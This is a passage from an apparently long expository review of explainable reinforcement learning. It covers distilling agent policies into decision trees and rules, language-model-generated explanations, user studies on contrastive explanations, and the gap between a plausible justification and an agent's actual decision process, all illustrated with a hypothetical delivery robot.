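The third step, which comes from an earlier method called DAgger, supplies examples of what to do in places where the agent never goes but a copy ends up by mistake. Suppose the first tree wrongly sends the delivery robot into a wet corridor that the agent always avoids. The original recordings contain no example of what to do there, so without step 3 the tree's next move would be a guess.

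VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. When it fits a new tree, it draws each example with a probability proportional to

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent expects if it follows its own policy from state *s*, and the second term is what it expects after the worst possible action. At the delivery robot's junction, the weight is 3 − 2 = 1. At the top of a staircase, where the right move might be worth 3 and the wrong one −20, the weight would be 23. The program would draw the staircase 23 times as often as the junction, so the tree would be more likely to choose the right move there.

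This makes the trees much smaller. To get a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, counting both questions and answers, while DAgger alone needed 7,967. The trees for other tasks varied enormously in size:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Original agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
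| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree for the pole has one question and two answers, so anyone can read it. The largest tree is hardly more readable than a neural network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules behind a single action in a deep tree, but people can't work through such a tree themselves. Some of the trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

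The questions in a tree are also only as readable as its inputs. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree quantities such as the position and speed of the ball, although the original agent worked from images. Questions about single pixels would have meant nothing to a reader.

### The same score from a different policy

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because programs can prove properties of them, such as that a controller never loses a game. A copy used for that purpose should perform well, but it may still describe the agent badly.

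An example in the VIPER paper shows that the copy that earns more reward can be the one that resembles the agent less. An agent on a line of states can earn the highest reward by walking left and turning down at one particular spot, or slightly less by walking to the far right end. A copy that always goes left matches the agent everywhere except at that spot, but earns nothing. A copy that always goes right contradicts the agent almost everywhere, but earns nearly as much. VIPER's measure ranks the second copy higher. It would be the better one to install, but a manager who read it as a description of the agent would expect the opposite of what the agent does.

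VIPER learns from the agent's own actions, so its trees will usually be closer to the agent than this. But Bastani and colleagues reported the reward the trees earned, not how often they agreed with the agent, so the trees' perfect scores don't show that they describe the agent accurately.

A copy can also have faults of its own. When the researchers checked the tree for simplified Pong, they found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it, which the original network did not do. They fixed this by adding one question at the top of the tree, then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses. This shows why readable policies are useful if the tree controls the paddle, but if the network still controls it, the manager would be worrying about a fault that the agent doesn't have. Anyone who presents a copy should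 therefore say whether the copy or the original is in control.

### Describing when an agent takes an action

A program can describe the states in which the agent takes each action, instead of copying the whole policy into one tree. A manager could then ask "when does the robot take the detour?" without proposing an alternative. Hayes and Shah (2017) built an early system for answering questions about robots' behaviour. According to Kim and colleagues, it used sentence templates.

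Simplifying a logical expression gives a short description to put in such a template. The program lists the states in which the robot takes the detour and describes each one with concepts. Suppose two entries are "wet floor, short detour, carrying a parcel" and "wet floor, short detour, not carrying a parcel". The parcel makes no difference, so the program can merge them into "wet floor and short detour". If the robot also takes the detour whenever something blocks the corridor, the description becomes "wet floor and short detour, or corridor blocked". With many concepts and no simple pattern, the description could become too long to be useful.

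*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from recordings of agents' actions. People supply the vocabulary, and the program looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the recorded actions. In a test with two simulated robots fetching shelves in a warehouse, one learned rule was that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Other rules are readable but hard to make sense of. In a game about reaching landmarks, one rule is that an agent moves right when a landmark is close to the south.

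To measure how well the rules fit an action *a*, the researchers calculate its activation rate:

$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ when the rules implied } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}$$

In the warehouse, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the rules still didn't account for most of what the robots did. They were much better at capturing when a robot loads a shelf than how it moves around, probably because a robot can make the same movement in many ways, such as turning left three times instead of right once.

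Even 30% may overstate how well the rules predict the agent's actions, because the activation rate doesn't penalise rules that also imply actions the agent did not take. A set of rules that implied every action in every state would score 100% but be useless for prediction. The researchers argue that objective measures like this one should complement user studies, but they did not test whether the rules helped anyone.

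They also found that the learned rules kept changing after the agents' rewards had levelled off. An agent that continues to train may therefore behave differently even though its performance looks the same, and a manager's approval based on last month's rules may be out of date.

### Rules that transfer to new places

Garrido-Merchán turns a trained network into an ordered list of rules in the programming language Prolog. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the action. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Nine rules learned on an 8-by-8 grid also worked on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids, with typical returns of 0.947 and 0.988 respectively. Decision trees that used exact cell coordinates had returns of zero on the new grids. A rule such as "go towards the key" still applies when the key is somewhere else because it doesn't depend on exact coordinates.

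The rules are short partly because a phrase like "towards the key" stands for a whole route-finding program, which accounts for walls and the locked door. People supplied that program, so the nine rules don't show how the original network finds a route.

It is possible to put a limit on how much reward a copy can lose. If *J* is the average total reward, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward or penalty in one step, and ε roughly the share of the agent's time spent in states where the copy would act differently, then

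$$J(\text{agent})-J(\text{copy})\le\frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This limit is often useless. With a discount rate of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and disagreement 1% of the time, it comes to 200. But total rewards in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no copy could lose more than 200 anyway. Garrido-Merchán therefore calculates how much reward each disagreement would lose, since many occur where two actions are almost equally good. In a similar task with two rooms, the resulting limits were typically about 13,700 times tighter. However, the calculation needs a complete model of the task and a list of every reachable state. The two-room task had 16,944 reachable states, and a real building would have far more.

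The last stage of the method edits the rules and keeps any change that increases the reward enough. In the two-room task, the final program earned the maximum possible reward in every run. It also beat the original network in all 15 runs where the network's training had stopped early. These edits make sense if the program will replace the network, but wherever the program acts differently to earn more reward, it no longer describes what the network does.

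### What language models add

Trees and rules supply the content of an explanation, meaning its claims about what the agent does and when. Language models are good at putting that content into words, but they can also produce content themselves from recordings or general knowledge about the world. Readers usually cannot tell from the finished text where its claims came from. In the three designs below, all from 2025, a language model explains another agent's choices rather than its own. The designs differ in how much of the content the language model supplies.

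### From a path in the tree to a paragraph

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) copy an agent's policy into a decision tree. When someone asks about an action, their program follows the tree from the first question to the answer that applies. A language model then writes an explanation based on this path, a description of the task and some examples.

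For the delivery robot, the path would be "wet stretch: yes; detour adds fewer than four moves: yes; take the detour". The language model might write that the robot is going around the wet floor to avoid slipping. Slipping does not appear in the path, so this reason would come from the language model's general knowledge. It happens to be correct here, but if the robot were avoiding grey tiles instead, the language model would have no information showing that.

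General knowledge did mislead a language model in the researchers' tests. In a simulated rescue mission, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents do this as soon as they can, while others explore every room first. The researchers picked moments when both kinds of agent would take the same action and had GPT-4, an older model, explain it. When GPT-4 was given the path, it identified the exploring agents' strategy correctly in 90% of cases. When it was given examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no information about that behaviour, it never identified the strategy correctly, because it mistook the exploring agents for the kind that starts rescue work immediately.

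A path covers only the current action, so it can be a poor basis for predicting the next one. When rescue agents were about to complete a step, such as reaching a room, GPT-4 predicted their next action correctly 40% of the time from explanations based on the path, compared with 75% from explanations based on recorded behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people. Each participant saw part of a mission, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations came from the language model with the path and some from the language model with recorded behaviour. Others gave the path in template sentences, and a human expert wrote the rest. The odds of a correct prediction with the language model's path-based explanations were:

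- 4 times as high as with no explanation;
- 14 times as high as with explanations based on recorded behaviour;
- 18 times as high as with the path in template sentences.

The path-based explanations did not differ significantly from the expert's. The template sentences started from the same path as the language model's explanations, so the language model's version must have helped through its wording or through what it inferred about the agent's aims. The ratios also suggest that the template sentences were worse than no explanation, although the researchers had not hypothesized this.

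Participants also marked anything in the explanations that they thought was false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations (false statements the language model had made up), and the hallucinations did not significantly reduce the accuracy of participants' predictions. The study had only 29 participants, so it could have missed an effect, but the false statements may also have been irrelevant to the agent's next move. If so, a prediction test can't show that an explanation is true, and a manager who approves an agent after reading an explanation may rely on a false statement in it.

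The path did reduce hallucinations considerably. The researchers conclude that designers should prevent hallucinations at the source, since readers can't be expected to catch them. However, the agents in these tests followed hand-written strategies, so that the researchers would know the true reasons for their actions. A tree might copy a trained neural network less accurately, and the language model would turn the tree's errors into equally convincing sentences. The participants were university students, who may not be typical of such a system's users.

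### A summary of everything the agent did

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model instead of a tree. A simple program turns each observation and action into words, such as "move forward", over 50 complete attempts at a task. GPT-4 Turbo then uses this record to write a summary of the agent's behaviour. The manager could get a page about the delivery robot's habits without asking about any particular junction. The language model supplies the wording and most of the content, because it also picks out the patterns in the record.

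To check the content, the researchers had six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the points the students had made, with partial matches counting as half. The students also judged the points that only the language model had made, and with these included, 82% of all its points were correct.

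None of the experts agreed with the language model's claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The record contained the agent's observations and actions, which could show that it turned at walls but not that it was checking for them. Claims about an agent's reasons are the hardest to test because experts can't see those reasons in a video either.

Another 192 people compared the summaries with videos of an agent's most important moments. After watching a longer video of the agent, 75.5% preferred the summaries. One person, who had noticed the agent turning unexpectedly at corners, wrote, "The summary explains why." But the language model had no access to the agent's policy, so any reason in the summaries was a guess.

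The participants then saw either a written summary or a video summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three short clips. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents, although the text is described in the abstract as matching or surpassing the videos. For one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate, which is a problem for someone who has to approve an agent.

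### Sending a question to the right tool

TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues' system for answering questions about an agent that controls water tanks, uses ordinary calculations for more of the content of its explanations. One language model reads the user's question and chooses a tool. The tools can measure which readings influenced an action most, split the expected reward by type and time, or simulate an alternative. Another language model then puts the result into words.

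The language model can first go wrong by choosing the wrong tool. The best model chose correctly 97.5% of the time with examples to follow and 96.6% without them, while the smallest model's accuracy without examples was 85%. Most of the mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle, so these mistakes may have done little harm. The best model also always identified details such as times and pump voltages correctly.

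Writing code for a policy that the user proposes is riskier. The researchers tested ten proposals in seven rounds, with up to ten attempts at each. Adding a second language model to diagnose errors greatly reduced the number of attempts and complete failures. Without it, the system often got stuck on the same error. Sometimes the code ran but did the wrong thing. In one case, the policy was supposed to keep a pump at its maximum whenever the water was below a level the user had named, but the code did not do this. A third language model is meant to catch such mistakes, since the user would otherwise see an accurate simulation of a policy they had not proposed.

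A language model also rewrites the reward function so that it returns each type of reward separately. This could help the porter if the delivery robot's engineers had recorded slips and moves together as "travel". But TalkToAgent gets the future rewards from a simulation, so it can't reveal an agent's false expectations.

The tools can be wrong too, and a language model can describe a wrong number from them as clearly as a correct one. Kim and colleagues found an error in their program for measuring the influence of each reading. Correcting it slightly changed the results and the explanations based on them, but not the paper's main conclusions.

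Finally, the system may misunderstand what the user wants to know. TalkToAgent treats words such as "bold" and "conservative" as instructions to change the pump settings more or less sharply. That is reasonable for a pump, but a porter who asks why the robot can't be bolder probably wants it to accept a greater risk of slipping. If the system simulated sharper turns instead, its numbers could all be correct without answering the porter's question.

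## Whether naming the alternative helps people understand

If the system knows which alternative the porter has in mind, it can explain the robot's choice in full or say only how the long way differs from the corridor. Many researchers expect the contrastive answer to work better because it is shorter and people naturally ask for it. But the listener has to keep the alternative in mind and know enough about it to understand the difference. For example, "like the corridor, but dry and three moves longer" is a short description of the long way, but it is useless to someone who has never seen the corridor.

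Naming the alternative does make explanations shorter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, by Michael Winikoff, describes an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of the office. The answer to "why your own card rather than a colleague's?" has only two, that the agent has a card and that it prefers using its own. Winikoff also compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once full answers had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer.

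What researchers disagree about is whether people can do more with the shorter answer. Two user studies point in different directions.

### A maze and a memorised rule

Narayanan and colleagues tested descriptions of a whole policy. Their agent moves around a 20-by-20 maze with some blocked squares. Participants first memorised the rule of another player, Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10, moves down otherwise, and stays put if something is in the way. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% could still apply Alice's rule correctly.

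The researchers described each of the agent's policies with two decision trees. The complete tree always gives the agent's action. The contrastive tree gives it only where the agent and Alice differ:

$$e(s)=\begin{cases}\pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s)\neq\pi_{\text{Alice}}(s)\\ \text{"same as Alice"} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers generated the policies from random rules instead of training an agent, and kept only policies that both trees matched in at least 99% of the states they tested. Any difference in the results therefore came from the form of the explanation, not its accuracy. A small tree had four or five possible answers, and a large one had nine or ten. The researchers chose policies that let them compare all four combinations of small and large trees.

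The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 each predicted the agent's action in eight situations, four with each kind of tree. Having told participants to put accuracy before speed, the researchers expected few mistakes and used response time as the main measure. Participants also rated the difficulty of each question.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Correct (complete / contrastive) |
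|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% / 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% / 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% / 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% / 80% |

The complete tree did better than the contrastive tree on time, difficulty or both whenever it was the same size or smaller, and no worse when it was larger. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, although the contrastive tree scored higher in the one combination where it was smaller, as its supporters would expect.

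One likely reason is that "same as Alice" still leaves the reader to recall Alice's rule and apply it to the marked square. The researchers chose the situations so that half of the contrastive questions required this. They suspect that keeping the rule in mind was tiring, but they did not test whether it was.

The results may not apply to much larger policies. Every tree had to fit on a screen, and Narayanan and colleagues think that contrastive explanations might work better than the complete tree if that tree were too big to follow. Some trees that copy real agents have thousands of nodes. The results also may not apply to people who couldn't already read a decision tree, because the study excluded them. They might have found an extra rule even harder, or they might have gained more from a smaller tree.

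### Pancakes and rescue drones

Winikoff tested explanations of individual actions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Both agents had hand-written goals and plans, so neither had learned its behaviour. A program selected the reasons for each explanation, and Winikoff put them into English. Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 respondents, removing those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. One group read full explanations of six actions, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each action and said which they preferred.

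| What the agent did | Contrastive explanation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station, so it did this instead of charging | Full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It is with the rescuer and has the undelivered supplies | No significant preference |
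| Flew towards the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | No significant preference |

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both agents significantly more than people who read full explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians with full explanations were 3.0 for one agent and 3.17 for the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which agent received which score. People in the contrastive group were also more confident that the agent had acted correctly in the first two situations, and felt they understood the agent better in the second situation. The groups did not differ in how they rated the explanations' quality or amount of detail.

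People who read no explanation had a median trust of 3.33 in the robot and 3.5 in the drone, and neither kind of explanation led to significantly different trust. In the third and fourth situations, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people who read none. Contrastive explanations may therefore have done better than full ones mainly because the full ones did harm. The full explanations included reasons that no reader needed, such as that the robot wanted to make pancakes, and Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex lower trust.

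The study is also a weak test of naming the alternative, because four of the six contrastive explanations didn't name it. The program used the alternative to decide which reasons to leave out, and readers saw only the remaining reasons. Participants also didn't have to predict what an agent would do, so the study measured how well they thought they understood the agents. Winikoff cites a 2021 driving study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

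### Describing a policy and answering a question

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they gave people different tasks. Narayanan and colleagues' participants had not asked why the agent departed from Alice's rule. They had learned the rule minutes earlier, for the experiment, and had no reason to expect the agent to follow it. A porter who asks "why not the corridor?" is already thinking about the corridor, so an answer that mentions it takes little extra effort to understand.

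The same reasoning suggests that contrast could help people understand a whole policy when they already know the alternative. Suppose the building manager has worked for years with a courier who always takes the shortest open route. The manager could easily remember that the robot does the same, except that it avoids a wet stretch if the detour adds fewer than four moves. A new manager would have to learn the courier's habits first, and might as well learn the robot's rule directly. This would account for both sets of results, but it is a guess, since neither study varied how familiar the alternative was.

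### Whose alternative it is

A foil can also be wrong for the person who receives the answer. Winikoff thinks this happened with the spatula. The program compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it in the air, so it left out that the first side was ready. A reader wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that.

The drone's flight to the charging station looks like a worse case. The drone had just accepted a request to guide a rescuer, so a reader would probably wonder why it wasn't doing that. The contrastive explanation instead compared flying to the station with charging the battery, and omitted that the battery was low. This was one of the two explanations that named the foil, but people still preferred the full version.

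The delivery robot could easily make the same mistake. Its second-best action is to take the corridor, so a program that picks the foil by Q-value will explain that the corridor is wet. If the porter meant the service door, this answer is true but leaves out the missing card. The program could never pick the door, because the ranking includes only actions the robot can take.

Guessing the porter's foil is hard for a machine. According to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), people infer an unstated foil by considering which alternatives stand out once they know what happened, and they may also favour foils they can explain. The language models in the study did not follow the human pattern and differed from one another. Their choices of foil did not consistently match their own judgments of what one would have expected to happen. The study suggests that people who ask a chatbot why-questions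 may need to state the foil.

When the foil is unstated, Winikoff's program can also find every alternative the agent could have chosen at that point and keep any reason that matters for at least one of them. If the delivery robot's engineers listed the door as an alternative, the porter would hear about both the wet floor and the missing card. This is safe, but each additional alternative can add reasons, so the answer may be nearly as long as a full explanation.

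A system could also predict the foil from what other people have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried this with 628 people and an AI adviser that was not a reinforcement learning agent. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For a character who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the adviser recommends pilates, but a model trained on other people's answers predicts that most people would pick resistance training. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation says that resistance training may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

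Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. The table shows the share of correct answers on the last five, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help during the middle 14 questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% |
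| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

Only the contrast with the predicted choice did significantly better than the one-sided explanation. Its lead over the contrast with a random exercise was borderline, and its lead over the contrast with the person's own choice was not significant. This is the best evidence that contrast can teach people something, but it also suggests that the foil may not have to be exactly the user's own, as long as it is plausible.

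Contrasting the advice with people's own choices also had two disadvantages. When people agreed with the adviser, there was nothing to contrast, so they received a one-sided explanation. When they disagreed, they had already committed to a choice before reading why it was wrong. People given this kind of explanation felt less competent than those given any other kind. A porter who asks "why not the service door?" has volunteered the alternative, so the answer may feel less like a correction.

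### Comparing an old policy with a new one

People may also need a contrast between two versions of the same agent. If engineers update the robot after the porter has corrected it a few times, the porter has to judge whether the new version is better than the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this with 280 people and an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava.

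In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent, corrected its moves and received an updated version. The updates came from a set of six policies that the researchers had trained in advance with different priorities. The program picked the one that agreed best with the corrections, which did not guarantee an improvement, and the researchers told participants that updates could make the agent worse. Three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep:

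- One group saw both versions on the board where they had just made their corrections.
- Another saw them on a random board.
- The third saw them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

A control group learned only that the agent had changed, and always received the new version.

The group that saw the largest difference was best at choosing the version with the higher average score across 18 boards. Their advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse, where 72.7% of their choices were correct, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. But people who saw the corrected board were better at judging whether the update had improved play on that board. Similarly, a replay of this morning's junction would show the porter whether the robot had learned that lesson, but might not show that it had started crossing wet floors elsewhere.

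This is good evidence for choosing a contrast carefully, but it doesn't show that a contrast is better than none. All three groups that made a choice saw both versions side by side. The control group made no choice, so its results measure only how often updates happened to help. The researchers also picked the most revealing board with the same scoring rule they used to mark the answers. They had told participants this rule, whereas engineers usually don't have a formula for what a porter wants.

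### Preference, satisfaction and understanding

Much of the disagreement about contrastive explanations comes from studies measuring different things. The easiest method is to ask people which explanation they like, as van der Waa and colleagues did in their pilot. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a system that steers ships away from collisions liked contrastive explanations, especially when they could compare the proposed manoeuvre with others. Their comments suggested showing the explanations on request instead of every time. The paper advises caution about these favourable opinions because part of the effect may wear off.

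How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how well it works. In the COViz study, most people gave their lowest ranking to the combination that had helped them most. Solomon and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between their three kinds of demonstration, although one was much better at exposing harmful updates. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much people learned and how competent they felt.

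*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found that people's confidence was only weakly related to whether they had correctly identified an agent's goal. Participants tried to work out the goal with the help of four kinds of explanation. They were right 34.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and only one of the four methods clearly beat guessing for every goal. Most of their ratings of the explanations were unrelated to whether they were right.

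Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore want researchers to test what people can do after reading an explanation. They propose several tests and point out problems with each:

| Test | What the person does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the agent's next move or moves | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
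| Goal | Picks the agent's overall aim from a list | Researchers must train several agents with different aims |
| Sub-goal | Picks what the agent is trying to do in the next few steps | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Changed circumstances | Works out what would make the agent act differently | A counterfactual explanation may contain the answer |
| Time | Answers while the researchers time them | Varies a lot for unrelated reasons |

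They also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, and Winikoff's results show why. In the StarCraft II study, people who received causal explanations did better on a prediction test than people who received none. But they could ask both "why?" and "why not?", so the study doesn't show that contrast caused the improvement.

Another practical test is whether an explanation helps people find faults. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) judges explanation methods by how much they help to repair agents. A porter won't repair the robot but needs to notice that it avoids grey tiles for no good reason.

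Tests should also check what people remember. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policies of two simulated robots and tested them again a day or so later. One group had to correct routes based on common mistakes, which resembles contrast with a predicted foil. This group was not significantly better than the control group at predicting the robots in either test. Only 39 people took part, and 30 returned for the second test. Everyone who made a mistake in training also saw their own route next to the robot's, so people in the control group who made mistakes also received a contrast, with their own route as the foil.

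### Trust that the agent deserves

Trust needs a different kind of test, because higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Winikoff counted higher trust as a success on the grounds that the two agents were trustworthy. In the exercise study, Buçinca and colleagues had the adviser give bad advice on some questions. People followed that advice 58% of the time, both with one-sided explanations and with explanations that used the predicted foil. In those cases the foil was even worse than the advice, so the comparison made the bad advice look good.

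A better measure is whether people rely more on good agents than on bad ones. At the end of Solomon and colleagues' study, participants could play the next round themselves or let the agent play, and their bonus depended on the score. Among people who had seen the most revealing boards, those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference.

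### An experiment that could settle the dispute

No study so far has separated naming the alternative from simply giving fewer reasons. To do so, researchers could show everyone the same trained robot and have them write down what they expected it to do before they read anything. That way, the effect of being asked would be the same for everyone. They would then assign people at random to one of five groups:

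- no explanation;
- a full explanation;
- a short explanation that gives the relevant reason without naming a foil, such as "the robot has no card";
- the same reason with the person's own foil, such as "the robot didn't use the service door because it has no card";
- a contrast with the robot's second-best action, the corridor.

Half of each group would see a robot that works correctly, and half would see one with a hidden fault, such as avoiding grey tiles. All participants would predict the robot's choices at new junctions, look for faults and decide whether to let it work alone, with money at stake in that decision. A second test a day later would measure what they remembered.

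If naming the alternative helps, the fourth group should do better than the third, which received the same reason. If those two groups did equally well and both did better than the group given the full explanation, the benefit would come from brevity. A gap between the last two groups would show how much understanding suffers when an explanation addresses the wrong foil. The researchers would need to run a separate version for whole policies, comparing two contrasts, one with a routine people have followed for years and one with a routine they memorised that morning.

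## Whether a simplified explanation is true of the agent

An explanation short enough for the porter has to leave things out, and few researchers object to that. The worse problem, and the one they dispute, is that a short, sensible explanation may give a good reason for the robot's choice that isn't why the robot made it.

Suppose builders had closed the corridor while the engineers were training the robot. The robot never went in, so its Q-value for the corridor is still the initial 0. The long way is worth 3, so the robot takes it. The corridor has since reopened, with its wet stretch, and the porter asks why the robot avoids it. "The floor is wet" is true, and it is a good reason to go the long way, since a corridor trip would bring only 2 on average. But the robot avoids the corridor because its estimate is 0, not because the floor is wet. If the porter mops the floor, a corridor trip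 will be worth 6, but a robot that has stopped learning will still avoid it.

### Task, behaviour and process

An explanation can be true of the task, of the policy's behaviour, or of the process that produced the choice. Here is one true statement of each kind about this robot:

| Statement | What it is true of | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor is wet, and slips are costly | The task | Inspect the floor and count slips |
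| The robot avoids the corridor, wet or dry | The policy's behaviour | Dry the floor and watch the robot |
| The robot values the corridor at 0 because it never tried it | The process behind the choice | Read its Q-values and training records |

A porter who only wants to know whether the longer route was the right choice this morning needs a fact about the task. Someone who wants to predict what the robot will do tomorrow needs a fact about its behaviour, and an engineer who wants to change that behaviour needs to know about the process that produces it.

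In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) similarly distinguish between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of its actions and its predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often mixed these up, which can make an explanation misleading or wrong. Their method measures how much each feature of a situation contributes to each of the three. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. For the robot that never saw the corridor, a wet floor lowers the outcome of a corridor trip by 4 points compared with a dry one, but contributes nothing to the robot's prediction, which is 0 either way.

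### Justifying a choice and explaining it

Sreedharan and colleagues' explanations of costs and preconditions describe the task, not how the agent came to prefer its plan. The same is true of the equations in Madumal and colleagues' causal graphs. Sreedharan and colleagues' program would therefore produce the same sentence about the wet floor whether a robot had learned to avoid slips or had never seen the corridor.

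Such a sentence justifies the choice by giving a good reason for it. It also explains the choice if the agent reasons soundly, which means that its estimates match the real costs and it chooses its plan because of those estimates. A planner that searches a correct model for the lowest-cost route meets both conditions. A reinforcement learning agent's estimates come from what it happened to experience in training, so someone has to check whether the agent meets these conditions.

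The gap matters less when the porter asks why the robot *can't* do something. The service door needs a card whatever the robot has learned, so the missing card fully explains why the robot can't use the door. But if the robot never trained with a card, it may still not use the door after it gets one.

### Right in 95 states out of 100

Simplified copies of a policy describe behaviour, so fidelity, the share of states in which the copy and the agent choose the same action, is an obvious but incomplete measure of them. Because fidelity is an average, a copy can score highly overall and still often choose differently from the agent in particular kinds of state.

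Suppose a properly trained robot meets 100 situations. In 95, the shortest route is dry and the robot takes it. In the other five, the shortest route is wet and the robot takes a detour. "The robot always takes the shortest route" is then a copy with 95% fidelity, and it is simpler than the true rule. But porters ask about the five detours, because they didn't expect them, and the copy is wrong about all five.

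More generally, let ε be the share of states in which the copy is wrong and *q* the share that people ask about. In the worst case, all the errors fall among the states people ask about, so the only guarantee is

$$\text{fidelity where people ask}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\epsilon}{q}$$

If a simplified explanation is wrong about the agent in 5% of states, it is right in at least 90% of the states people ask about when they ask about half of all states, and in at least 75% when they ask about a fifth. If they ask about only one state in twenty, it could be wrong in all of them.

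VIPER's weighting doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a tree more accurate where mistakes lose more reward, and a surprising choice may make little difference to the reward. At the delivery robot's junction, for example, the two routes differ by only one point.

Even perfect fidelity can mislead if the test situations are too much alike. The robot that never trained in the corridor might have been recorded only on trips when the floor was wet. "The robot avoids the corridor when it is wet" would then match every trip. The copy would fail only on a dry floor, where the robot would still avoid the corridor, so a useful test has to include situations missing from the recordings.

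### What a Q-value cannot reveal

An engineer can't always avoid these problems by working backwards from the agent's Q-values. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that Q-values don't contain enough information to recover the future that an agent's choice of action was based on.

The proof uses a small game in which an agent starts at a fork and can go up or down. On either path it then chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, and the game ends. Since the best total on both paths is 2, an agent that has learned the game perfectly gives both actions at the fork a value of 2, and nobody can tell from that number which path the agent expects to follow.

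The delivery robot's values are ambiguous in the same way. A porter deciding whether to fetch a mop would need to know whether the route is wet, but a value of 3 could mean either a dry route of seven moves (10 − 7 = 3) or a route of three moves with one wet stretch (10 − 3 − 4 = 3).

Yau and colleagues state their theorem for tasks with more than one best policy, and conclude that no method applied after training can recover the agent's expectations. That conclusion goes further than the example, because an engineer with all the Q-values, the tie-breaking rule and an accurate simulator could run the agent and see which path it takes. But the run would show what will happen now, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. The researchers list several reasons for this mismatch, including chance events, biases in the learning method and an environment that has changed since training.

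### Recording expectations during training

Their remedy is to keep a second record while the agent learns. An agent that uses Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate after every step. With *α* for the learning rate, *r* for the reward it just received and $a^*$ for the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, the rule is

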